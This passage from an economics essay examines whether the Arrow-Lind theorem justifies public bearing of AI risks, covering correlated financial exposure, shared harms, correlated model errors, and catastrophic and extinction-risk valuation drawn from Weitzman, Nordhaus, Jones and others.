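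The stock market adds to the exposure. The value of listed US companies had reached 226 percent of annual output by January 2026, up from 132 percent in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 10 percent fall in share prices would therefore wipe out wealth equal to about 23 percent of a year's output, compared with 13 percent in 2001. Savers would struggle to avoid such a fall because a handful of American technology companies dominate global share portfolios, according to International Banker's *Technology Concentration Is Increasing Risk Across Global Equity Portfolios* (2026).

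Debt is growing as well. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with investment-grade credit ratings.

Many AI companies also finance one another. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. In these deals, investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a funded company got into trouble, its backers would lose expected sales as well as the value of their investment.

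These links matter even if AI has little to do with the ordinary business cycle. Suppose the public owned ten AI projects like the one in the example, and all ten succeeded or failed together. Their combined standard deviation would be $1 trillion. Even if their returns were independent of all other income, the total cost of risk would be $80 billion, or $8 billion per project. That is ten times the cost of risk for a single project held alone, and it would offset most of each project's expected gain.

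### Booms and crashes

During an investment boom, AI's beta is probably positive, meaning its returns tend to rise and fall with the economy. Spending on data centers becomes income for builders and chipmakers, and rising share prices encourage shareholders to spend more. The IMF (2025) saw a parallel with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when optimism about a new technology raised share prices, investment and consumption together. The usual concern with a public project is that a weak economy will reduce its returns. AI could also weaken the economy, and the covariance is the same whichever way the influence runs.

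A collapse in AI share prices would also reflect AI's positive beta, since the wider economy would weaken at the same time. In the IMF's scenarios, AI that delivers on its promises raises global activity by 0.3 percent in 2026, while a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, lowers global growth by 0.4 percent.

That is a small loss, since 0.4 percent of a $50,000 income is $200. If $200 were the standard deviation of incomes, even a correlation of 0.8 would add only $0.64 billion to the cost of risk for the $10 billion project. On those numbers, taxpayers could almost ignore the risk.

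The scenario probably understates the danger. It dates from October 2025, before the borrowing in 2026, and describes a moderate correction averaged over the world. Central banks have since become more concerned. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) found that AI companies' valuations rested on "very ambitious earnings expectations," and that if earnings disappointed, the effects could spread across assets and countries. The review also warned of "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI companies, as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The Bank of England said that AI financing had made it more likely that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once.

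Some evidence suggests that AI's returns are less closely tied to the wider economy. The Bank of England also reported that swings in expectations about AI earnings had so far caused limited spillovers between markets, and the ECB did not consider banks' direct exposure to AI assets material. In 2026, AI investment was strong while energy costs hurt the rest of the economy, so AI made total income steadier that year. But one year is too little to establish a correlation, and an economy that depends on AI investment in this way is also more exposed if the industry fails.

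### When profits rise and wages fall

AI might instead make its owners richer while reducing the incomes of many workers. According to Kurtenbach, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva estimated that AI would eventually affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, including jobs it improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates. If profits and wages moved in opposite directions, a single beta for the whole economy could be misleading.

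Suppose four-fifths of taxpayers are workers who earn $50,000. Their incomes have a standard deviation of $5,000 and a correlation of −0.3 with the AI project's returns. The other fifth are owners who receive $200,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000 and a correlation of 0.8. Everyone has a relative risk aversion of 2, so *a* is 0.00004 for workers and 0.00001 for owners.

The covariance term would be −$6 billion if everyone were a worker and $16 billion if everyone were an owner. Weighting these by the size of each group gives −$4.8 billion plus $3.2 billion, or −$1.6 billion. The project would therefore be worth more to the public than its expected return, even though its beta is positive and it does best when national income is high. This is because workers gain more from the protection than owners lose from the added risk.

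This works only if the state pays out the returns equally. A proportional tax cut would give most to the owners and least to workers whose wages had fallen, which would undo much of the protection.

A worker could try to get the same protection privately by buying AI shares. If AI made the worker's skills less valuable and AI companies more profitable, gains on the shares would replace some of the lost wages. The shares might be worth holding as insurance even for an investor who thought them overpriced.

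But a worker would have to buy a lot of shares to make up for lost income. Someone who expects to lose $20,000 a year for ten years would need a gain of $200,000, ignoring interest. Even if the shares tripled in price, they would have to invest $100,000 at the start, which is twice the household's annual income. Those at the highest risk of losing their jobs may also have the least to invest.

AI could also eliminate jobs without enriching the shareholders of any particular company. Competing companies might pass the savings on to customers, or the profits might go to a company that the worker doesn't own shares in, perhaps one that isn't listed. If enough people bought AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, the price would rise in advance and leave less to gain. In an ordinary crash, this insurance would fail badly because the shares would fall just as a recession was costing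 people their jobs. Equal public stakes would help workers who have too little to invest, but they would not protect anyone if wages and AI profits fell together.

### Safety work that pays off in bad years

Some AI investments should have a negative beta. A system that stops an AI-assisted attack on banks or power grids is most valuable in a year when such attacks would otherwise cause widespread losses. Such a project can be worth funding even if it loses money on average.

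The OECD illustrates this with a farmer who earns £4,000 in a year with a flood and £5,000 otherwise. The chance of a flood is 20 percent. Flood defenses have a net payoff of £350 if there is a flood and cost £100 if there isn't, so on average the farmer loses £10 by building them. With a relative risk aversion of 1, the variance of the payoff adds a cost of £3.40. But the payoff's negative covariance with income adds a benefit of £15, so the defenses are worth about £1.60 overall.

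Sharing such a project among many people makes it more attractive. If many farmers with the same pattern of income shared the flood defenses, the £3.40 cost would shrink toward zero while the £15 benefit remained, and the value of the defenses would approach £5. Public funding therefore suits this kind of risk particularly well, as long as everyone sharing the project is also exposed to the flood.

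Gollier gives pandemic treatment capacity and strategic petroleum reserves as examples of public investments that provide insurance in this sense. In 2026, the ECB credited withdrawals from petroleum reserves with keeping energy markets steadier during the supply disruption.

AI safety work does not automatically count as insurance. Research that makes a model more reliable may mainly increase its sales, and so share the industry's positive beta. Even preventing harm can have a positive beta if the harm is greatest when people are rich. Gollier cites research on DICE, a climate-economy model, in which the beta of climate damages is close to 1 because damages are larger in a more prosperous future. Serious AI accidents might likewise be most likely if AI had spread widely and made people much richer. Preventing a modest accident then would mostly benefit people who were already doing well.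 The work would count as insurance only if the accident would otherwise leave them poorer than if AI had made little progress.

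## Shared harm: damage that does not shrink as the population grows

Taxpayers can divide a financial loss among themselves, because each dollar one of them pays is a dollar the others don't have to. Many harms to people can't be divided this way. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down the power grid, one household's loss of heat doesn't reduce its neighbors' loss. Arrow and Lind's assumption that each person's share of a project becomes negligible as the population grows therefore holds for the cost of repairing the grid, but not for the harm people suffer during the blackout.

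Suppose an AI accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost every person $5,000. The expected loss is $50 per person. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 5,000², or 247,500, so with *a* at 0.00004 the cost of risk is about $5 per person. For 250 million people, that comes to $1.2 billion, on top of an expected loss of $12.5 billion.

An equally likely accident could instead destroy $1.25 trillion of public property, which taxpayers replace in equal shares. In a population of 250 million, this would also cost each person $5,000. The two cases differ only when the population changes.

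| Population | Total cost of risk, fixed bill of $1.25 trillion | Total cost of risk, $5,000 of harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 250 million | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 500 million | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1 billion | $0.3 billion | $5.0 billion |

When the harm is a public bad, doubling the population doubles both the expected loss and the cost of risk, so the cost of risk adds about a tenth to the expected loss whatever the country's size. A government that ignored this cost would make a fairly modest mistake, probably smaller than its uncertainty about the accident's probability. The mistake grows with the size of the harm. At $20,000 per person, the cost of risk adds about 40 percent to the expected loss, and the small-gamble formula understates the cost of risk for losses that large.

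### Why redistribution doesn't help

Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, derive both columns of the table from one formula. They treat the population as a single decision-maker that shares out any total gain or loss in the best possible way. If its *n* members are identical, the group is only 1/*n* as averse to a gamble over its total income as each member is to a gamble over their own. This gives:

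total cost of risk = (*a*/*n*) × variance of the total loss / 2

Arrow and Lind found that when *n* people split a fixed bill, the total cost of bearing the risk falls as *n* grows, because the bill's variance stays the same. If everyone suffers the harm in full, the total loss is *n* times one person's loss and its variance is *n*² times as large. The cost of bearing the risk depends on that variance divided by *n*, so it rises with the population. Mäler and Fisher credit this result to Anthony Fisher's 1973 paper on Arrow and Lind's theorem and environmental externalities, which are side effects, such as pollution, that a project's owners don't pay for.

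Moving money between people after the accident doesn't reduce the cost of a public bad, because everyone has lost the same amount and nobody is better placed to pay. The derivation already allows the government to make such transfers freely.

Some harms fall between a fixed bill and a pure public bad. Spreading them over more people reduces the total cost of risk only if the total loss grows more slowly than the square root of the population. If a country with four times as many people suffered twice the total loss from an outage, its total cost of risk would be the same as the smaller country's.

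### Projects that grow and losses that concentrate

Foldes and Rees list public goods as one of three exceptions to the premise that each person's share is negligible. Another is a project that must grow with the population, although its total cost of risk rises only if the added parts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a country of 500 million people needs two $10 billion AI projects like the one that served 250 million. If their results are independent, the total cost of risk stays at $0.8 billion while the expected gain doubles. Local faults in an electricity grid may be nearly independent, but the results of data centers that run the same model and depend on the same demand are not.

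The remaining exception is an effect that falls on a small group. Foldes and Rees point out that any project can have such an effect, even if nobody designed it with that group in mind. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an AI system running a town's water supply will fail and cost each of the 100,000 residents $10,000. The cost of risk is about $20 per resident, or $2 million in total, and a larger national population does not reduce it.

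If the government promises to compensate the residents, the $1 billion bill comes to $4 for each of 250 million taxpayers, and the total cost of risk falls from $2 million to about $800.

Most real projects combine effects that can be divided among people with effects that each person bears in full. If the shared part of the $5,000 accident were $2,500 per person, its cost of risk would fall to a quarter, about $0.3 billion for 250 million people, but it would still double if the population doubled. In a large enough population, the shared part accounts for almost all of the cost of risk.

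Economists who extended Arrow and Lind's model to such mixtures found an exception. If people become much less averse to risk as they grow richer, the cost of risk can rise as more of a project's benefits become divisible. This is because a benefit that everyone enjoys in full can make people rich enough to mind the project's risk less. The exception offers little reassurance when the project causes harm, because a shared harm leaves everyone poorer.

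### Separate errors in separate products

AI harms differ in how many people they affect at once. At one extreme are unrelated failures, such as an AI legal assistant inventing a precedent for one law firm and a billing tool overcharging one clinic's patients. Pooling suits such errors. Chichilnisky explains in *The economics of global environmental risks* that pooling requires a large number of small, similar and statistically independent risks.

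Suppose 10,000 firms use different AI products, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. On average, 100 firms lose a total of $100 million, with a standard deviation of only about $10 million. An insurer could cover all 10,000 for a little over $10,000 each. It can spread the remaining variation across its shareholders, so there is no obvious need for taxpayers to bear any of the risk.

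*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that build on or use other developers' models. There are enough of these companies for insurers to pool their risks, as long as insurers exclude or cap losses that could hit many clients at once. This is a major condition, because many products run on the same few models.

### One flaw in a model that thousands of firms use

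If the same 10,000 firms all rely on one model, a single flaw could cost each of them $1 million on the same day. With a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the actual loss is now either nothing or $10 billion. If the flaw occurs, an insurer that had set aside $150 million would be $9.85 billion short, and the shortfall would be larger if it had insured more firms.

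*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulation that measures harm in arbitrary units. Each AI system's own faults cause 0.15 units of harm on average, and a common shock has a 3 percent chance of adding 1 unit to every system. The expected harm is therefore 0.18 per system. Adding systems averages out their separate faults, but the average harm per system in the worst 5 percent of cases never falls below 0.75, because the common shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases.

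Spreading the loss among taxpayers still works even when pooling fails. If the government covered the $10 billion, each of 250 million taxpayers would face a 1 percent chance of paying $40. Their total cost of risk would be about $80,000, which is trivial compared with the expected loss of $100 million. Among third-party harms from AI, losses from a flaw like this probably fit Arrow and Lind's argument best, provided that firms lose only money and the failure doesn't also cause a recession.

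Firms might try to restore independence by using different models. This should help somewhat, since systems built on the same base model can fail together on the same inputs, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies and have different designs.

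The evidence conflicts on how much the choice of provider matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company had more errors in common. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that sharing a provider did not predict the most worrying correlations. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also treats company labels as weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring how models behave. An insurer cannot derive a figure for correlated damages from these findings, because two models can share many wrong answers without causing an expensive accident. But the findings do suggest that counting providers will overstate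 how diversified the firms are.

Shared errors can also concentrate harm on a few people. If many employers use models with the same blind spot, all of them may reject the same applicant. The loss might be small for the economy but ruinous for that applicant. The size of the population would not help the applicant unless someone paid compensation.

### A release that endangers everyone

At the other extreme, a developer publishes a model that someone uses to create a dangerous pathogen. Neither pooling the risk nor spreading the loss among taxpayers can help, because one event harms everyone and the taxpayers are the victims. If the government pays each person $5,000 for their losses, it has to collect $5,000 from each person.

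Fewer people might be hit, and this makes a difference. Chichilnisky separates uncertainty about how many people a disaster will harm from uncertainty about whether a particular person will be among them. Mutual insurance, in which the unharmed compensate the harmed, deals with the uncertainty about who is hit. Suppose a rare accident costs each victim $5,000 and strikes people at random:

- If it hits 1 percent of the population, equal sharing costs everyone $50 and removes about 99 percent of the cost of risk.
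- If it hits half the population, everyone pays $2,500, and sharing removes about half the cost.
- If it hits 90 percent, everyone pays $4,500, and sharing removes only about a tenth.

Sharing a risk generally removes a fraction of its cost roughly equal to the fraction of people who escape harm. Chichilnisky proposes that people also trade securities whose payments depend on how many are harmed. But such a security is useful only if the seller can still pay after the disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI agents "all but uninsurable" in conventional private markets, because the losses would be enormous and correlated.

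Prevention, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the population grows. Halving the 1 percent chance of the $5,000 accident is worth about $27 to each person, or $6.9 billion to 250 million people. It is worth twice as much to 500 million people, but a safeguard built into the model might cost no more.

### Compensation for property and for death

A defender of the theorem could reply that the government can compensate the victims and divide the cost among the public. This is often true of lost property. The 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, caused an estimated $30 billion of property damage, according to *economics of catastrophes*. Divided among Japan's roughly 125 million people, that would have been about $240 each, a manageable sum even though many households in Kobe lost their homes.

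*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites vaccine injury programs and international conventions on nuclear liability as precedents for compensating people harmed by technology. It also raises the question of why public money should underwrite private AI risks when AI, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. The theorem cannot answer that question. It concerns the cost of bearing a risk, and a low cost does not justify having taxpayers bear the risk for free.

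Compensation works much less well for death. The Kobe earthquake killed more than 5,000 people. Paying $1 million for each of 5,000 deaths would have cost about $40 per resident of Japan, and the bereaved families might have needed the money badly. But while the whole country could have shared the cost of the payments, the people who died would still have borne their own loss in full.

Mäler (2002) considered a similar difficulty in an earlier version of *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*. For some people, no amount of money might make up for lung cancer, so the expected compensation for any risk of it, however small, would be infinite. Yet smokers accept such a risk, so the right price for it can't be infinite. A government can therefore put a value on reducing a small risk of death, even though it can't compensate the dead.

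Mäler divides the cost of illness into a part people can insure, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and a part they can't, including much of the suffering. Adding up only the insured costs omits both the expected suffering and people's aversion to the risk of it. A treasury would make the same mistake if it measured the harm from a lethal AI accident by the claims it had paid.

### Victims outside the taxing country

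Most of Kobe's property losses stayed in Japan, which spread little of its risk internationally. Divided among everyone in the world at the time, the damage would have come to about $5 per person. AI adds another difficulty because the people it harms may live in a different country from the taxpayers who share in the developer's success.

Suppose an American model has a 1 percent chance of costing 5 million people $5,000 each in a country where incomes average $10,000. The expected loss is $250 million. Under the utility curve used earlier (minus one divided by income), the cost of risk adds another $245 million. If 250 million American taxpayers promised full compensation, they would face a 1 percent chance of paying $100 each, and the cost of risk would fall to about $0.5 million.

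The American government may have little reason to make that promise, and the victims may have no practical way to sue. Private insurance may not compensate them either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that relying on insurance could entrench unequal access to compensation where insurance markets are weak, and suggests that governments or international institutions may need to intervene. If nobody pays, an American calculation that counts only gains and losses to American taxpayers will leave out almost $500 million of harm.

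## Catastrophic losses: when the stakes are too large to average

An AI accident that costs everyone $5,000 would take a tenth of a $50,000 income. The small-gamble formula for the cost of risk works well for losses of that size, but it fails for an accident that destroys most of what people have. Arrow and Lind's theorem fails there too, because it also requires each person's stake to be small relative to their income.

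### Where the small-gamble formula fails

The formula gave a cost of risk of about $400 for the household's 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of its income, but the true cost is about $3,700. The true figure is calculated from the full utility function, −1/income. The household's average utility is −(0.99/50,000 + 0.01/5,000), or −0.0000218. A certain income of about $45,900 would give the same utility, and that is about $3,700 less than the expected income of $49,550.

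The formula is inaccurate because it uses the curvature of the utility curve only at $50,000. At $5,000, the household's risk aversion, *a*, is ten times as high, and an extra dollar adds a hundred times as much utility.

| Share of income lost, with a 1% chance | Expected loss | Cost of risk by the formula | Exact cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| 50% | $250 | $124 | $245 |
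| 90% | $450 | $401 | $3,678 |
| 99% | $495 | $485 | $24,379 |
| 99.9% | $500 | $494 | $44,951 |

In the last row, the household would give up about 91 percent of its income to escape a 1 percent chance of ruin. The figures assume a relative risk aversion of 2 and depend heavily on that choice. If it were 1, the cost of risk would be about $700 for a 90 percent loss and $2,800 for a 99.9 percent loss.

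If an AI accident threatened 250 million people at once with the 90 percent loss, a risk-neutral government would spend up to $112.5 billion to remove the danger, while the people themselves would pay about $1 trillion. Spreading the loss would not help, because nobody would escape it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The table holds the probability at 1 percent, but larger disasters are usually less likely. The total cost then depends on whether the probability falls faster than the harm grows.

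Suppose the household has a 1 percent chance of falling to $5,000, a 0.1 percent chance of falling to $500, a 0.01 percent chance of falling to $50, and so on without end. Its expected loss in money is only about $505. But each disaster does ten times as much harm to utility as the one before and is a tenth as likely, so each adds the same amount to the expected harm. The household would give up half its income to avoid the first ten disasters, 91 percent to avoid the first hundred, and everything to avoid them all. If each disaster were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, the household would pay only about $8,000 to avoid them all.

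Probabilities that fall this slowly can arise simply from a lack of evidence, as Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed with what he called the dismal theorem. In outline:

1. Future growth in consumption follows a distribution such as a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
2. People estimate its width from a limited number of observations. They can't rule out a much wider curve, so their forecast has to average over many possible widths. This gives it a "fat tail," in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a single bell curve.
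3. As disasters get worse, their probability falls as a power of their size (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially.
4. The exponential eventually outpaces the power, however much data people have. The amount they would give up today for one certain extra dollar in the future therefore has no upper limit.

Weitzman's example was climate change. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 percent and above 20°C at 1 percent, but called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates." There is even less evidence on AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

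The theorem doesn't apply to every AI risk, however. Weitzman excluded uncertainty that affects only a small part of a society's wealth, because the possible loss is then limited. Third-party risk has no such limit, but shareholders and lenders can't lose more than they put in, so financial risk mostly falls under this exclusion unless a collapse brings down the wider economy.

Weitzman avoided infinite answers by assuming that consumption can't fall below the level at which people die. He calculated this floor from the value of a statistical life, which is what a group would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If a life is worth a hundred times annual consumption and relative risk aversion is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of current consumption. Weitzman thought the survival of civilization might be worth far more per person, and a value of a thousand times annual consumption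 would lower the floor to 0.1 percent.

The household facing the endless series of disasters would pay about $8,300 to avoid it with a floor of $500, and about $11,500 with a floor of $50. Both amounts are finite, but they depend on the floor, and nobody knows what it is. Weitzman made the same point about any method of removing the infinity.

### Replies to the theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argued that the type of utility function Weitzman used is unrealistic. He gave the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under that type of function, society should pay however unlikely the collision was, even if the odds were one in a number with a million zeros. He suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

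Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c* raised to the power *k*, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite if *k* + 2 is greater than relative risk aversion. It is finite when *k* is 1.5 and relative risk aversion is 2.5, but not when they are 1 and 3.5. In historical data on collapses in consumption, Nordhaus found no tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is reassuring about wars and depressions, but it is weak evidence about a technology that did not exist when they happened.

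Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examined three kinds of reply:

- Some economists argued that the theorem has little relevance to policy. If the first dollar saved for the future is infinitely valuable, society should save more than a dollar, and the value of further saving soon becomes finite. Millner answered that this assumes the savings will survive the catastrophe. AI safety research offers no such guarantee, since it may make a disaster less likely but doesn't leave the survivors a protected reserve.
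- Others questioned the fat tail. Millner agreed that different statistical assumptions would remove it, but pointed out that any chance of consumption falling to zero makes the expected loss infinite if relative risk aversion is at least 1.
- The objection to the utility function is the one Millner accepted. A function that doesn't fall without limit gives finite answers, but someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be.

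That decision is harder for a society than for one person. Millner showed that the loss to society can be unlimited even if each person's loss is limited, because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority can dominate the total. He also noted that the usual calculations ignore changes in population, although a catastrophe might kill many people.

The asteroid example is a good reason not to base AI policy solely on an infinite expected loss. But a finite loss can be far too large for a government to treat as a small gamble.

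### Several catastrophes at once

A government that takes AI catastrophes seriously also has to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that the rule of preventing each one if the benefit exceeds the cost can fail.

In their simplest example, two future disasters will each halve consumption, and relative risk aversion is 2. If there were only one disaster, society would give up 33 percent of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. When both are coming, averting just the first is worth 40 percent, because people value protection more when they expect to be poorer. Averting both is worth 60 percent, less than the 80 percent found by adding the value of averting each one alone.

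If averting each of two disasters costs 35 percent of consumption, society should avert one and accept the other. After paying to avert the first, it would be willing to give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the 35 percent required.

Dealing with the worst threat first can also be a mistake. In another example, averting the largest of three catastrophes is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent. Averting each of the other two is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. A society that could avert only one should choose the largest, but if it could avert any number of them, it should avert only the two smaller ones.

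These interactions matter much less for a program that costs 1 percent of consumption, unless there are many such programs, and they disappear if relative risk aversion is 1. Martin and Pindyck also found that halving the likelihood of a type of catastrophe can be worth more than half as much as eliminating it. If eliminating it is worth 40 percent of consumption, halving its likelihood is worth 25 percent when relative risk aversion is 2.

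### How much extinction risk growth could justify

The catastrophes Martin and Pindyck model make people poorer but leave them alive. Jones studies extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), weighing the growth AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone.

In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption to the average American. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of annual consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

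With a relative risk aversion of 1, society should stop after 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction by that point is about one in three. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and would have faced a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, another year costs 12 percent of consumption, and society shouldn't start at all.

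Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in return for permanent benefits:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% annual growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

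When relative risk aversion is above 1, consumption can provide only a limited amount of utility, so even infinite wealth justifies only a little more risk. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also found that tolerance of extinction risk is very low when relative risk aversion is above 1 and much higher otherwise.

The estimates that Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected fall on both sides of this divide, so evidence from ordinary financial choices can't settle whether society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or refuse a one-in-twenty chance. Jones found the extreme results at values of 1 or below unappealing, which is a reasonable objection but also a moral judgment.

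The public might not agree on an acceptable risk either. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 4 percent annual risk in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. At the same relative risk aversion, it lowers the risk worth taking for infinite consumption from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because the model includes the longer lives of all future generations. In a simpler example, Jones notes that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has reason to doubt that total years of life measure everything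 extinction would destroy.

### What prevention would be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI development will go ahead and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual economic output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year.

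How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main scenario, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

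Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent, or about $850 a year per American, in 65 percent of simulations, and zero in 33 percent. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the figure in the main scenario to 29.5 percent.

The 65 percent is not the probability that spending 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile. It is the share of simulations in which it was, and so depends on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

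- the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the main scenario);
- the number of years before the danger arrives (10);
- the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6).

The product in the main scenario is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

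Jones's assumptions about the risk look low compared with many experts' estimates. The simulations use values between 0 and 2 percent, whereas the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Raising the upper limit to 10 percent increases average spending to 20.7 percent of GDP.

But estimates of the chance of catastrophe often measure different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single probability can mislead unless it comes with a time horizon, clear assumptions and a definition of the outcome. One estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI development continues at full speed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, interprets this catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. People might survive that,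 so multiplying 75 percent by $10 million per person could count some survivors as dead. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) goes further and objects that Jones takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

The effectiveness of spending is even less certain. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his model, a regulator limits the danger to roughly 1 percent a month and allows 30 months for development. Without new safety research, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving would take at least 2.9 months, even with all of the developer's computing power. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the danger limit and the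 deadline.

Doing the safety research first could still be very worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, one such policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, but they suggest that money may not be the main constraint, because a government can raise a safety budget faster than researchers can learn how to use it.

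### Money, lives and many deaths at once

A government that is risk-neutral about money ignores the cost of risk but still counts the expected loss. If it values lives at $10 million each, a 1 percent chance of killing 250 million people is an expected loss of $25 trillion, even with no allowance for risk aversion. Arrow and Lind's theorem therefore gives no reason to neglect a deadly AI risk.

Being risk-neutral about lives means treating a 1 percent chance of a million deaths as equivalent to 10,000 certain deaths. Jones's models use this assumption, so a 10 percent chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

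Even if society is risk-neutral about lives, a very small risk of catastrophe can be unacceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerned a physics experiment, argues that society should regard *N* deaths as at least *N* times as bad as one. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. On this view, if it would be wrong to run an experiment certain to kill eight people, it would also be wrong to run one that carried this risk.

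In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), some survey respondents rejected any gamble for society that involved death, whatever the odds. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks*, discuss experiments in which people imagined being paid $220,000 to swallow one of a billion pills, only one of them deadly. If a life is valued at $10 million, that one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent. Anyone who refuses is acting as if their life were worth more than $220 trillion. They argue that risk aversion can't explain the answers people gave, and that economists need a different theory of choice for catastrophes.

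Aversion to many deaths at once can also conflict with fairness. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of dying, the risk is shared equally, but there is a 25 percent chance that both die. Ralph Keeney described this conflict in 1980. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) extends it to cases where nobody knows how closely the individual risks are linked, and finds that sharing risk more equally then makes the total loss more uncertain. Arrow and Lind's remedy of spreading risk makes financial losses easier to bear, but it can make a mass disaster possible when the stakes are lives.

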